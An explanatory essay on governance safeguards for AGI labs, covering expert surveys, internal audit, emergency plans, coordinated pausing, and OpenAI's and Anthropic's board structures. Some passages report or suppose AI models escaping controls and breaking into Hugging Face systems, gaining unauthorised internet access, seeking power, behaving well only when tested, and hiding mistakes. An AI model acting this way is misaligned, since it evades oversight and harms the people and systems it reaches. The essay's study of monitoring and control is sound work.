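# Which corporate-governance safeguards should AGI labs adopt?

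## Which safeguards do experts say AGI labs should adopt?

Corporate governance is the set of roles, rules and checks through which a company makes decisions and holds the people making them to account. Its two main parts are the board of directors and management, which consists of the chief executive and the other senior executives who run the business day to day. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it oversees management. Most directors work part-time and learn much of what they know about the company from its executives. Many governance safeguards are therefore ways of getting bad news to the board without relying on the people whose work it concerns.

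Corporate-governance safeguards matter more than usual at AGI labs, companies whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the usual examples, but the term also covers companies such as Microsoft and Meta that do similar research. A lab largely decides for itself what to train, how hard to test it, when to release it and what to do if it misbehaves. The people who gain from releasing a model quickly are often the ones who judge whether it is safe. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, because many of the key details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives this as a reason for independent audits of AI companies.

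A board risk committee is a small standing group of directors who oversee how the company manages risk. An internal audit team checks whether that risk management works and reports to the board rather than to senior executives. An emergency response plan sets out in advance when and how to restrict, withdraw or switch off an AI system. Proposals for labs usually add a chief risk officer (a senior executive responsible for risk across the company), external audits, and enterprise risk management, which is a company-wide framework for finding and treating risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 companies' safety policies, groups most of these measures under risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them, who audits them, and how the board oversees the process.

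### The GovAI survey

In early 2023, there was no settled list of what a responsible lab should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed specialists to find out which practices they already supported. All seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In their simple model of how rules develop, companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislators turn the standards into law. The survey was meant to help best practices emerge.

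They invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society (think tanks and non-profits), and 51 (55.4%) replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated statements of the form "AGI labs should..." from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or chose "I don't know". Of the 50 statements, 30 were compulsory and 20 optional. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or 13 to 22 seconds per statement.

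Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues supported almost all of its 50 statements. The mean response was 1.39, a little under halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. The governance statements in the table got less support than the statements about testing models. The table's first and last rows are included for comparison.

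| AGI labs should... | Mean | Agree | Disagree | "I don't know" | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| assess risks before deployment | 1.90 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51 |
| have and practise an emergency response plan | 1.65 | 96.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 51 |
| have a board risk committee | 1.39 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% | 37 |
| have a chief risk officer | 1.38 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 38 |
| commission outside audits of their governance | 1.34 | 86.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 37 |
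| have an internal audit team | 1.29 | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 51 |
| implement enterprise risk management | 1.00 | 56.9% | 5.9% | 25.5% | 51 |
| notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 0.44 | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 38 |

The emergency plan ranks clearly first among the governance items, and only one of 51 respondents disagreed with it. The next four items are too close to rank. Their mean scores span 0.10 points, while the standard error on each (roughly, how far chance in sampling could shift it) is between 0.13 and 0.18. Their order also depends on the measure. Internal audit has a lower mean than the board risk committee but a higher percentage of respondents agreeing, partly because the means exclude "I don't know" answers and the percentages include them.

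That choice matters most for enterprise risk management, where thirteen people said they did not know, the highest share for any statement. Of the 38 who gave a view, 29 agreed, or about three in four. The statement gave two technical frameworks as examples, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 31000. The authors suspected that many respondents had heard of neither, so the low score partly reflects unfamiliarity.

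Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority agreement, though few people opposed it. Of 38 people, 16 agreed, 5 disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

Experts rated outside audits of models higher (1.80) than outside audits of the governance of the companies that build them (1.34). Schuett and colleagues suggested that this is because governance audits are less well known. The gap may also reflect their choice of respondents. They picked people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, many of whom have probably thought longer about testing a model than about organising a company.

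### Are lab staff keener than everyone else?

Respondents from labs seemed to like the practices best, with a reported mean of 1.54, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The authors took this as a sign that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. That would be encouraging if true, because lab staff would have to work under the safeguards, but the evidence for it is weak.

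The authors used a Mann–Whitney U test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first scores higher (a tie counts as half). Twenty-five lab respondents and 13 academics make 325 pairs, so U cannot exceed 325, but the published figure is 325,295. A U that large can only come from pooling the ratings, so that a person who answered all 50 statements counts 50 times. Someone who generally favors safety rules will rate most of the statements highly, so their ratings are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Pooling makes the sample look much bigger than it is and the difference between the groups look much more certain (the reported p-value is below 0.001).

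The comparison with civil society is even odder, because the published U of 1,106,715 is impossible for the group sizes the paper gives. U cannot exceed the number of pairs, and even with pooling, 25 people and 13 people answering every statement make at most 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs.

The averages also don't match the paper's table of each group's mean on each statement. Averaging the table's columns gives about 1.42 for labs, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, so labs no longer rank first. The table covers 11 academics rather than 13, which might explain some of the discrepancy.

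The authors found no significant differences between sectors on individual statements and warned that groups this small make such tests unreliable, so the differences below could all be noise. Lab respondents did not seem uniformly keen on the governance items. They gave internal audit 1.12, the lowest score of the three groups, while academics gave it 1.73. They also gave the lowest scores to enterprise risk management (0.71, against 1.38 for academics) and to pausing training when dangerous capabilities appear (1.36, against 1.91). The order reversed for board risk committees, which lab respondents gave 1.61 and academics 1.00.

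### How much of a consensus is it?

*New Survey*, a June 2023 summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues of their own work, reported "overwhelming support" for many of the practices. That is a fair description of the respondents' views, but how far it applies to other people depends on who the respondents were and what they were shown.

To decide whom to survey, the authors chose sectors, then organisations, then individuals, and they conceded that the sample was probably biased towards experts they already knew. Twenty-five of the 51 respondents said they worked at a lab. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 were at Google DeepMind and one was at Anthropic. None were at OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, though 18 respondents stayed anonymous. One named respondent belonged to GovAI itself.

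The selection also favoured people with a track record in AGI safety and governance, which left little room for people who doubt the whole AGI-safety enterprise. Schuett and colleagues recommended that later surveys include safety engineers, people who study organisations, and people from aviation and nuclear power. On questions such as whether labs need internal audit, this gap seems more serious than the small sample, because someone who has run an audit department or investigated an accident at a plant knows things about how such arrangements fail that an AI policy researcher may not.

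Two outside reviewers raised similar worries. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published their assessments in May 2025. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) reported in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly and thought it valuable for policy, though the second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest. The first evaluator listed "over-representation of safety-minded respondents" among the main limitations in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025).

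Another objection concerns the statements, some of which Schuett and colleagues drew from what labs were already doing or planning to do. An evaluator quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* pointed out that lab employees may have just been agreeing with their own employers' practices. This is a good point about red teaming (hiring people to attack a system in search of weaknesses), which several labs already did. It is much weaker for board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit, because Schuett and colleagues had found no public sign in 2023 that any lab had them.

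When the authors asked what was missing from the list, respondents proposed another 50 practices, including whistleblower protection and an independent board with technical expertise in AI safety and a mandate to put society ahead of shareholders. It is unknown how respondents as a whole would have rated these additions.

The survey's wording is a bigger problem. According to the excerpts in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, the items mostly capture "agreement in principle". An evaluator asked whether respondents would still want red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed releases. The questionnaire didn't mention cost or require respondents to prioritize among safeguards. It also didn't give a date, so some respondents may have been thinking of next year and others of the time just before AGI.

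Schuett and colleagues anticipated this. They wrote in the original paper that the abstract framing was deliberate and had probably raised the level of agreement, and they called the result "a feature, not a bug". They wanted to find out which practices had broad support before working out the details. That is a reasonable defence of the survey as a way of drawing up a shortlist, but it doesn't help a lab that has to design the safeguards. For example, the survey's statement on risk committees covers both a committee of independent directors with the power to stop a launch and one that only meets twice a year to hear presentations.

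Twenty-one of the invited experts attended a workshop that the authors held on 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open, and discussed some of the missing costs. They said that a lab might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did the same, and that each lab can tell itself a less responsible competitor will build AGI first. They also mentioned antitrust law and the danger that a lab's records of the risks it has found could be used as evidence in a lawsuit against it. This danger directly discourages good internal audits, which require putting those risks in writing.

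One evaluator thought the paper's policy conclusions went too far. Schuett and colleagues had written that their findings suggest labs need to improve their risk management, and the evaluator found it "difficult to see how this conclusion can be reached" from the results. The criticism is right about the ratings, because a survey of what labs *should* do cannot show what they lack. But Schuett and colleagues also searched public information about the labs, and their recommendation depends on both sources.

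### Would the safeguards reduce risk?

Agreement that labs should have a safeguard is not evidence that the safeguard works. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons, so we cannot tell whether, for example, they back internal audit because they have seen it prevent disasters or because it sounds like good practice and they lose nothing by supporting it.

In a later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came closer to the right question by asking experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They approached 303 people and got 76 complete responses (25%). They also asked each respondent to choose the ten measures that would work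 best in combination, which forces at least some ranking.

Depending on the risk, 59% to 79% of respondents agreed that "risk-focused governance structures" would reduce it, and more than 40% put them in their top ten measures. Agreement was higher for reporting safety incidents (70% to 91%) and assessing risks before deployment (70% to 86%). Respondents in both surveys were more confident about examining models than about reorganising companies. The two samples are skewed differently, since only 7.9% of the later one came from industry. But the surveys are not fully independent, because Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both papers and Uuk and colleagues took many of their measures from the GovAI list.

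Uuk and colleagues grouped board risk committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards, internal audit teams and a rule that several people must authorise key decisions into a single survey item, so the results don't show which of these the respondents had confidence in. Respondents were also told to assume that the law required each measure, that the company carried it out well and that a competent regulator was watching. Several objected that these were large "ifs", and Uuk and colleagues accepted that the survey may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures. A voluntary committee at an unregulated lab is neither required by law nor overseen by a regulator, so it doesn't meet these assumptions even if the lab runs it well.

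In written comments, many respondents called governance structures helpful, and several thought them a necessary foundation but not enough alone. Others worried about bureaucracy and a false sense of security. One respondent, drawing on experience in finance, said companies there had often gamed such structures or found them ineffective. Uuk and colleagues concluded that respondents had less confidence in measures that relied solely on a company's internal processes without independent oversight.

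Emergency plans had weaker support in the 2024 survey, where the nearest item was safety drills, meaning regular practice of an emergency response plan. Respondents thought drills most useful in fast-moving situations such as a cyberattack and of little use against slow harms like bias, and some feared they would come "too little, too late". Drills did not make the authors' list of eight priority measures, but the governance bundle and whistleblower protection did. In 2023, whistleblower protection had appeared only as a suggestion from respondents.

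## How would risk committees, internal audit and emergency plans work in a lab?

Companies usually run a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team as parts of one system. The standard design is the three lines model, which is especially common in banks. The people who build and sell a product manage its risks, a separate risk team advises and challenges them, and internal audit checks the work of both. Jonas Schuett, the lead author of the GovAI survey, had applied the model to AI companies a few months earlier in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), which set out who would do what.

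### A release decision under the three lines model

Suppose a lab wants to release a model that can carry out long programming tasks on customers' computers. This example is invented, but the roles in it come from Schuett.

The product team is responsible for managing the risk. Its researchers test whether the model will help with cyberattacks, add filters where it does, and write up the results. They should catch and fix most problems, because they know the model best. But they also want to launch it, so they may read an ambiguous result as a pass.

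The write-up then goes to a risk team under the chief risk officer. Someone there notices that the researchers tested the model without internet access, although customers will give it internet access. The product and security teams each thought the other had covered that case. Schuett calls this a gap in risk coverage, and closing such gaps is one of the main benefits he expects from the three lines of defense model. The chief risk officer asks for new tests and reports the remaining risk to both the chief executive and the board risk committee. Reporting to the committee matters most when the chief executive wants to launch anyway.

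Internal audit checks whether the lab's process for assessing a model's safety can be trusted, rather than judging the model's safety itself. For example, auditors reviewing the last few releases might find that the product team had left failed runs out of the test results it gave the risk team. The risk team would probably have missed this, because it saw only what the product team showed it. The head of internal audit would report the problem to the directors, usually through the board's audit committee.

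The chief risk officer has now told the board risk committee how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit has told the board how far to trust that assessment. The committee's directors can ask for a delay until the researchers have redone the tests, or take the matter to the full board, which can replace the chief executive. They are the only people in this chain who can deal with executives who understand a risk but accept more of it than the board would. How much the committee can do by itself depends on the powers the board has given it.

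Schuett also advised against simply handing the risk team's job to a lab's existing safety, ethics or policy staff, who rarely see risk management as their responsibility. Big technology companies already had internal auditors and needed to teach them about AI, but smaller labs had no internal auditors, as far as he could tell.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023; revised in 2024 for the journal *Risk Analysis*) argues for the third line at more length. A safety team that tests its own company's models is not internal audit in this sense, because it isn't independent of senior executives.

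Schuett's most developed argument for internal audit is that it could find safety practices that don't work. A lab may never test for some dangerous capability, or its tests may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. The people who run the tests have often built the model too. Auditors could also check whether a lab keeps its own promises. One such promise is to halt development when safeguards lag behind a model's capabilities, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among the features that labs' policies share. But a pause costs so much that the people deciding on one have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Schuett proposes that auditors attend their meetings, interview staff and read the documents.

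Schuett also expects internal audit to keep directors better informed, since executives may tell them only what they want to hear. It would give employees somewhere to take a concern without going public. In his example, an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal audit could take the case to the board. Schuett admits this is not a typical job for auditors.

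He acknowledges that internal audits have limits. They can slow a lab down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that could have added weeks or months. Senior executives can also win auditors over informally, whatever the formal reporting lines are. The value of audits also depends on the auditors' ability, but few people know both AI and auditing, and nobody has yet developed an audit method for frontier AI.

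Schuett thinks labs should plan for these problems rather than give up on internal audit. He sees outside auditors as a complement to internal ones. They help against capture, but they may lack context, labs hesitate to show them sensitive research, and their audits usually cover a single point in time. He also argues that voluntary adoption won't be enough and that governments will eventually need to regulate. This seems right, because capture is the hardest of these problems for a lab to fix alone. If a lab paid its internal auditors partly in shares, they would profit from a quick release like everyone else there.

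Schuett did not specify what the auditors would do from day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses this and compares three things auditors could examine.

| Auditors examine... | For example | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model | tests for dangerous capabilities, filters | fast | high | high |
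| the systems around it | access controls, monitoring, incident response | moderately | medium | medium |
| governance | board oversight, release approvals, escalation | slowly | low | low |

These ratings are the authors' judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest where internal audit would add most. Labs already pay outside organisations to test their models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of similar checks on company-wide governance. Auditing a model also doesn't stop someone from stealing it.

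Gomez and colleagues favour a head of internal audit employed by the lab, who can bring in outside specialists. The auditors' access could range from organisation charts to code and activity logs. More access improves audits but raises the risk of a leak, so they suggest giving different auditors different levels of access. They also recommend auditing some things more often than others. They put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a lab that audited its release process once a year would make about three releases between audits.

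### What banking can and can't tell us

Banks have long experience with these structures, but much of the evidence Schuett collected shows only that companies use them. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the three lines model. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said the same, as did 96% of those in financial institutions. The respondents in both surveys were internal auditors, whose employers by definition already had at least one of the three lines. The first survey also excluded people who had never heard of the model.

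Schuett found no high-quality studies on whether the model reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. One survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited units of the same company, and managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. Comparing units within the same company is sensible, but the sample is small, and an audit may make managers feel safer even if the risk hasn't fallen. Other studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud, though fraud is a fairly familiar problem that auditors know how to recognize.

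After widespread failures of risk management helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–2008, regulators took much more interest in chief risk officers and board risk committees, and began recommending the three lines model. Their response shows that they thought banks lacked these safeguards, but it doesn't show whether adding them worked.

Critics writing after the financial crisis doubted that the three lines of defence model would work. Arndorfer and Minto, whose 2015 paper Schuett summarises, argued that banks had rewarded risk-takers for profit rather than caution, that risk teams were too close to the risk-takers and often lacked the expertise to challenge them, and that internal audit was only as good as the individual auditors. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) reported the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". They still considered the model the most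 carefully worked-out system available, but said its effectiveness was untested.

All of this could happen at a lab, and the shortage of expertise might be worse there, because the people best able to challenge a training run are often those the lab most wants to work on it. Schuett treats the model's failure to prevent past scandals as weak evidence against it and its popularity as weak evidence for it. Its popularity probably deserves even less weight than that, since many banks adopted the model when their supervisors were recommending it.

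### Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power, and recommends that labs do much of their risk work before the final training run. OpenAI has borrowed the idea of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

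It also matters who reads the safety case. Airlines and reactor operators answer to regulators who can stop them. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, aviation authorities around the world grounded the type in March 2019, without needing Boeing's consent. The EU's AI Act now requires frontier labs to have a safety policy (Fortune, 2026), but when OpenAI stopped training in 2026, it decided for itself when to stop and when to restart.

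Aviation and nuclear engineers can also consult decades of accident records. Schuett points out that labs have little historical data and must often rely on forecasts of harms that have never happened. Unlike a valve, a model might also learn to detect when it is being tested and behave well only then.

### Emergency plans, step by step

An emergency plan is useful only if the lab has decided beforehand which events call for action and who can order it at any hour, and has checked that its engineers can carry it out. Customers also need warning that a model could become unavailable overnight, so that a hospital, for example, doesn't build its records system around it. Staff then have to practise the plan.

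Once a model is in use, the lab watches for signs of trouble, decides whether they are real, and chooses a response. Policy researchers call these responses deployment corrections. The mildest is to block particular users. A lab can also cap how much each person uses the model, switch off a feature such as internet access, forbid certain uses, or restrict the model to trusted customers. More drastically, it can withdraw the model completely or, in an extreme case, delete it. Having several options makes it easier to act early, because managers who must choose between doing nothing and shutting down a major product will tend to wait for more evidence.

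These corrections work only while the lab controls the model. If the lab has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy.

Afterwards the lab has to find the cause, fix it and decide how much access to restore. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case, involving a model the company was using internally for long tasks. Staff paused access after seeing failures that existing tests had missed. They then built new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. The public had never used this model, so emergency plans need to cover training and internal use as well as released products.

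The last step is telling the public. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that new OpenAI rules let any employee flag suspected misbehaviour by a model. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security duties can delay any case. The earliest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, about 11 months before the disclosure, so meeting these targets would be a big improvement. An employee who is overruled on disclosure can appeal to senior leadership. In Schuett's design, the employee could go to internal audit and through it to the board.

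### Could labs pause together?

A lab that pauses alone may lose ground to rivals that are building something equally dangerous. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) therefore proposes that labs pause together. Each lab would test its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, the lab would pause the relevant work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. The labs would then study the danger and put safeguards in place, and each would resume only when it met agreed safety thresholds.

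Alaga and Schuett describe four ways pausing could work. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement to pause under set conditions. They could also hire the same auditor and agree that all will pause if any one lab's model fails its tests. Finally, the law could require the tests and the pauses.

The main legal obstacle is competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products. A signed agreement between labs looks most like a cartel, however good its purpose. Separate voluntary pauses carry less legal risk, but any lab can ignore them. Sharing one auditor could reduce the sensitive information that labs exchange, but they would still be agreeing to pause. A legal requirement to pause would largely solve the problem, if governments can write one in time. The main practical obstacle is that the scheme depends on labs notifying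 each other about dangerous models, and notifying other labs was the least popular practice in the GovAI survey.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September 2026 about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. The rivals may not see the need. When OpenAI announced its own pause a month earlier, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The leading labs had by then signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development, which is a much weaker commitment than stopping when another lab's model fails a test.

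### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's controls during a security evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which runs could restart. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

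It is debatable whether this met OpenAI's earlier promise. In its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached the "Critical" risk level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August it concluded that a model called Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks. Many Astra workloads stopped, but some training and testing continued under the company's strictest security rules. OpenAI could fairly reply that its evidence was preliminary and that it had specified the safeguards. But the company was interpreting its own promise with a major product at stake, GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched by 11 September. Schuett wants an auditor involved in just this kind of situation.

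The August document also contained a rule for emergencies. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule because doubt leads to a pause instead of a longer discussion.

Soon afterwards, on 20 September, an AI agent in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but staff took 2.5 hours to stop the job, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An alert about a model reaching the internet presumably belongs in the top category, in which case staff exceeded the time limit by about two hours. OpenAI then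 paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

OpenAI has since built a faster switch. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Engineers built the switch into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

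The 35 seconds start only when someone has decided to stop. If OpenAI's staff spent most of those 2.5 hours in September deciding, a faster switch would have saved little time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a change that may be more useful. As 日本時事新聞 reported, the system now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. That removes the delay for one clear-cut kind of emergency, but someone will still have to judge other kinds, such as a model that has been hiding its mistakes.

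OpenAI also delayed a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Management listened to the researchers, so the case doesn't show whether the board would have stopped the launch if management hadn't.

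## Can boards, trusts and ethics boards overrule a lab's leaders?

Boards matter most when management ignores safety warnings. The board of directors, a nonprofit or trust that appoints the directors, or an ethics board might then step in. Their chances of overruling management depend on their legal powers and on whether staff and investors will accept the decision.

### Ethics boards

An ethics board advises a company on ethical questions and, in stronger versions, monitors its directors. A company that sets one up has five main choices: what the board is responsible for, how it is legally structured, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, and what resources it gets.

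In 2019 Google chose the wrong members for an outside council on AI, including the president of a right-wing think tank and the chief executive of a drone company. Employees petitioned to remove them, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board for three years. In June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its 11 members resigned. Resigning in public was probably the strongest action they could take, but it left Axon without a working ethics board.

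An ethics board's legal structure determines whether it can enforce its decisions or only resign when the company ignores them. If a company signs a contract to follow the board's decisions and then breaks it, the company will usually have to pay compensation but won't have to follow the decisions. A board that holds a special class of shares is in a stronger position, because courts will typically enforce the rights attached to those shares. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, relies on a contract. Meta funds it several years ahead through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish the board by cutting its budget.

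Critics have nevertheless accused the Oversight Board of ethics washing, or adopting ethical principles or bodies for show without changing what the company does. They say it avoids controversial decisions and measures its own success poorly. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, warned in 2020 that critics who make such accusations can also dismiss useful work. Axon's ethics board illustrates her point. In 2019 the company accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras, which suggests that an ethics board can change a decision when the company is willing to listen.

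Bodies inside a larger company are even weaker, because senior management can close them. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether to go ahead with a model. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Microsoft's Aether committee advises leadership on AI, and its Office of Responsible AI sets company-wide rules. Microsoft kept both in 2023 but cut a separate ethics team that had helped product designers apply the rules.

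### How OpenAI's board lost to its chief executive

OpenAI's board had much more power than any ethics board. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the whole organisation, including the for-profit companies that raised money and employed the staff. Its directors did not answer to shareholders and had no duty to make a profit.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

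*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers an explanation. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments under market pressure. They were thinking of pressure from shareholders, from which OpenAI had protected its board. But OpenAI had paid its staff and Microsoft partly with a share of future profits, and it couldn't operate without either. The chapter calls such people and companies "superstakeholders".

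OpenAI's employees had a lot to lose. Investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares, and after the dismissal some pulled out and considered valuing the shares at zero. When a sale finally closed in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The employees threatened to resign en masse, and they could leave easily because Microsoft promised jobs to all of them. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had said earlier in 2023 that losing access to its servers would effectively paralyse the company's work.

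The directors therefore had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but insisting on it might have left the company without staff. It is less clear that money was the staff's main motive, and the chapter describes its account as partly speculation. Some employees may have been loyal to Altman, or may have objected to losing him without a detailed explanation.

The case is also an imperfect test of whether a board can stop something dangerous, because an independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about AI safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said the board had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Former directors later testified in court that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026).

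A board in this position needs evidence it can show to staff and investors. OpenAI's directors accused the chief executive of withholding information, which is hard for directors to document by themselves. Internal auditors might have given them a written record, which employees might have found more persuasive than a short public statement.

### What OpenAI's restructuring changed

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would receive a "significant" stake in the PBC. Critics feared that the nonprofit would only hand out charitable grants while others ran the business. Elon Musk, an early funder who now owned a rival lab, had already sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its mission. In February 2025,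 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the company, which Altman rejected. A jury ruled against Musk's lawsuit in May 2026.

OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025, but the nonprofit kept control. Now called the OpenAI Foundation, it owns 26% of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan. As Stokel-Walker reports, OpenAI's agreement with California also covers the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the foundation's directors. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

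This is a big improvement on the 2023 arrangements. A committee that objects to a model can now stop it without dismissing anyone, and staff are much less likely to resign over a delayed release than over the loss of their chief executive.

The committee still has to learn of a problem in time and decide to use this power. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee overrules it.

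Independence is another difficulty, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the final settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined that board and the committee in September 2026, also has no seat on the commercial board, but he attends its meetings as a non-voting observer.

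Christiano takes the risks of AI seriously. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also asked outsiders to judge labs by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could help by publishing how often the committee has delayed a release or demanded changes, since outsiders can't distinguish a committee that never objects from one whose demands management always meets.

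### What Anthropic's trust can and cannot do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with an unusual addition, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no equity in the company, so they would not profit from a risky release.

The trust's power comes from a single share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, says this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The share generally carries no other votes. A second special share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. People who bought shares when Anthropic went public in November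 2026 can therefore be outvoted on almost everything.

Lichtenberg (2026) describes some limits on the founders' share in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the number of founders in their joint company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so its relative power should grow as founders leave.

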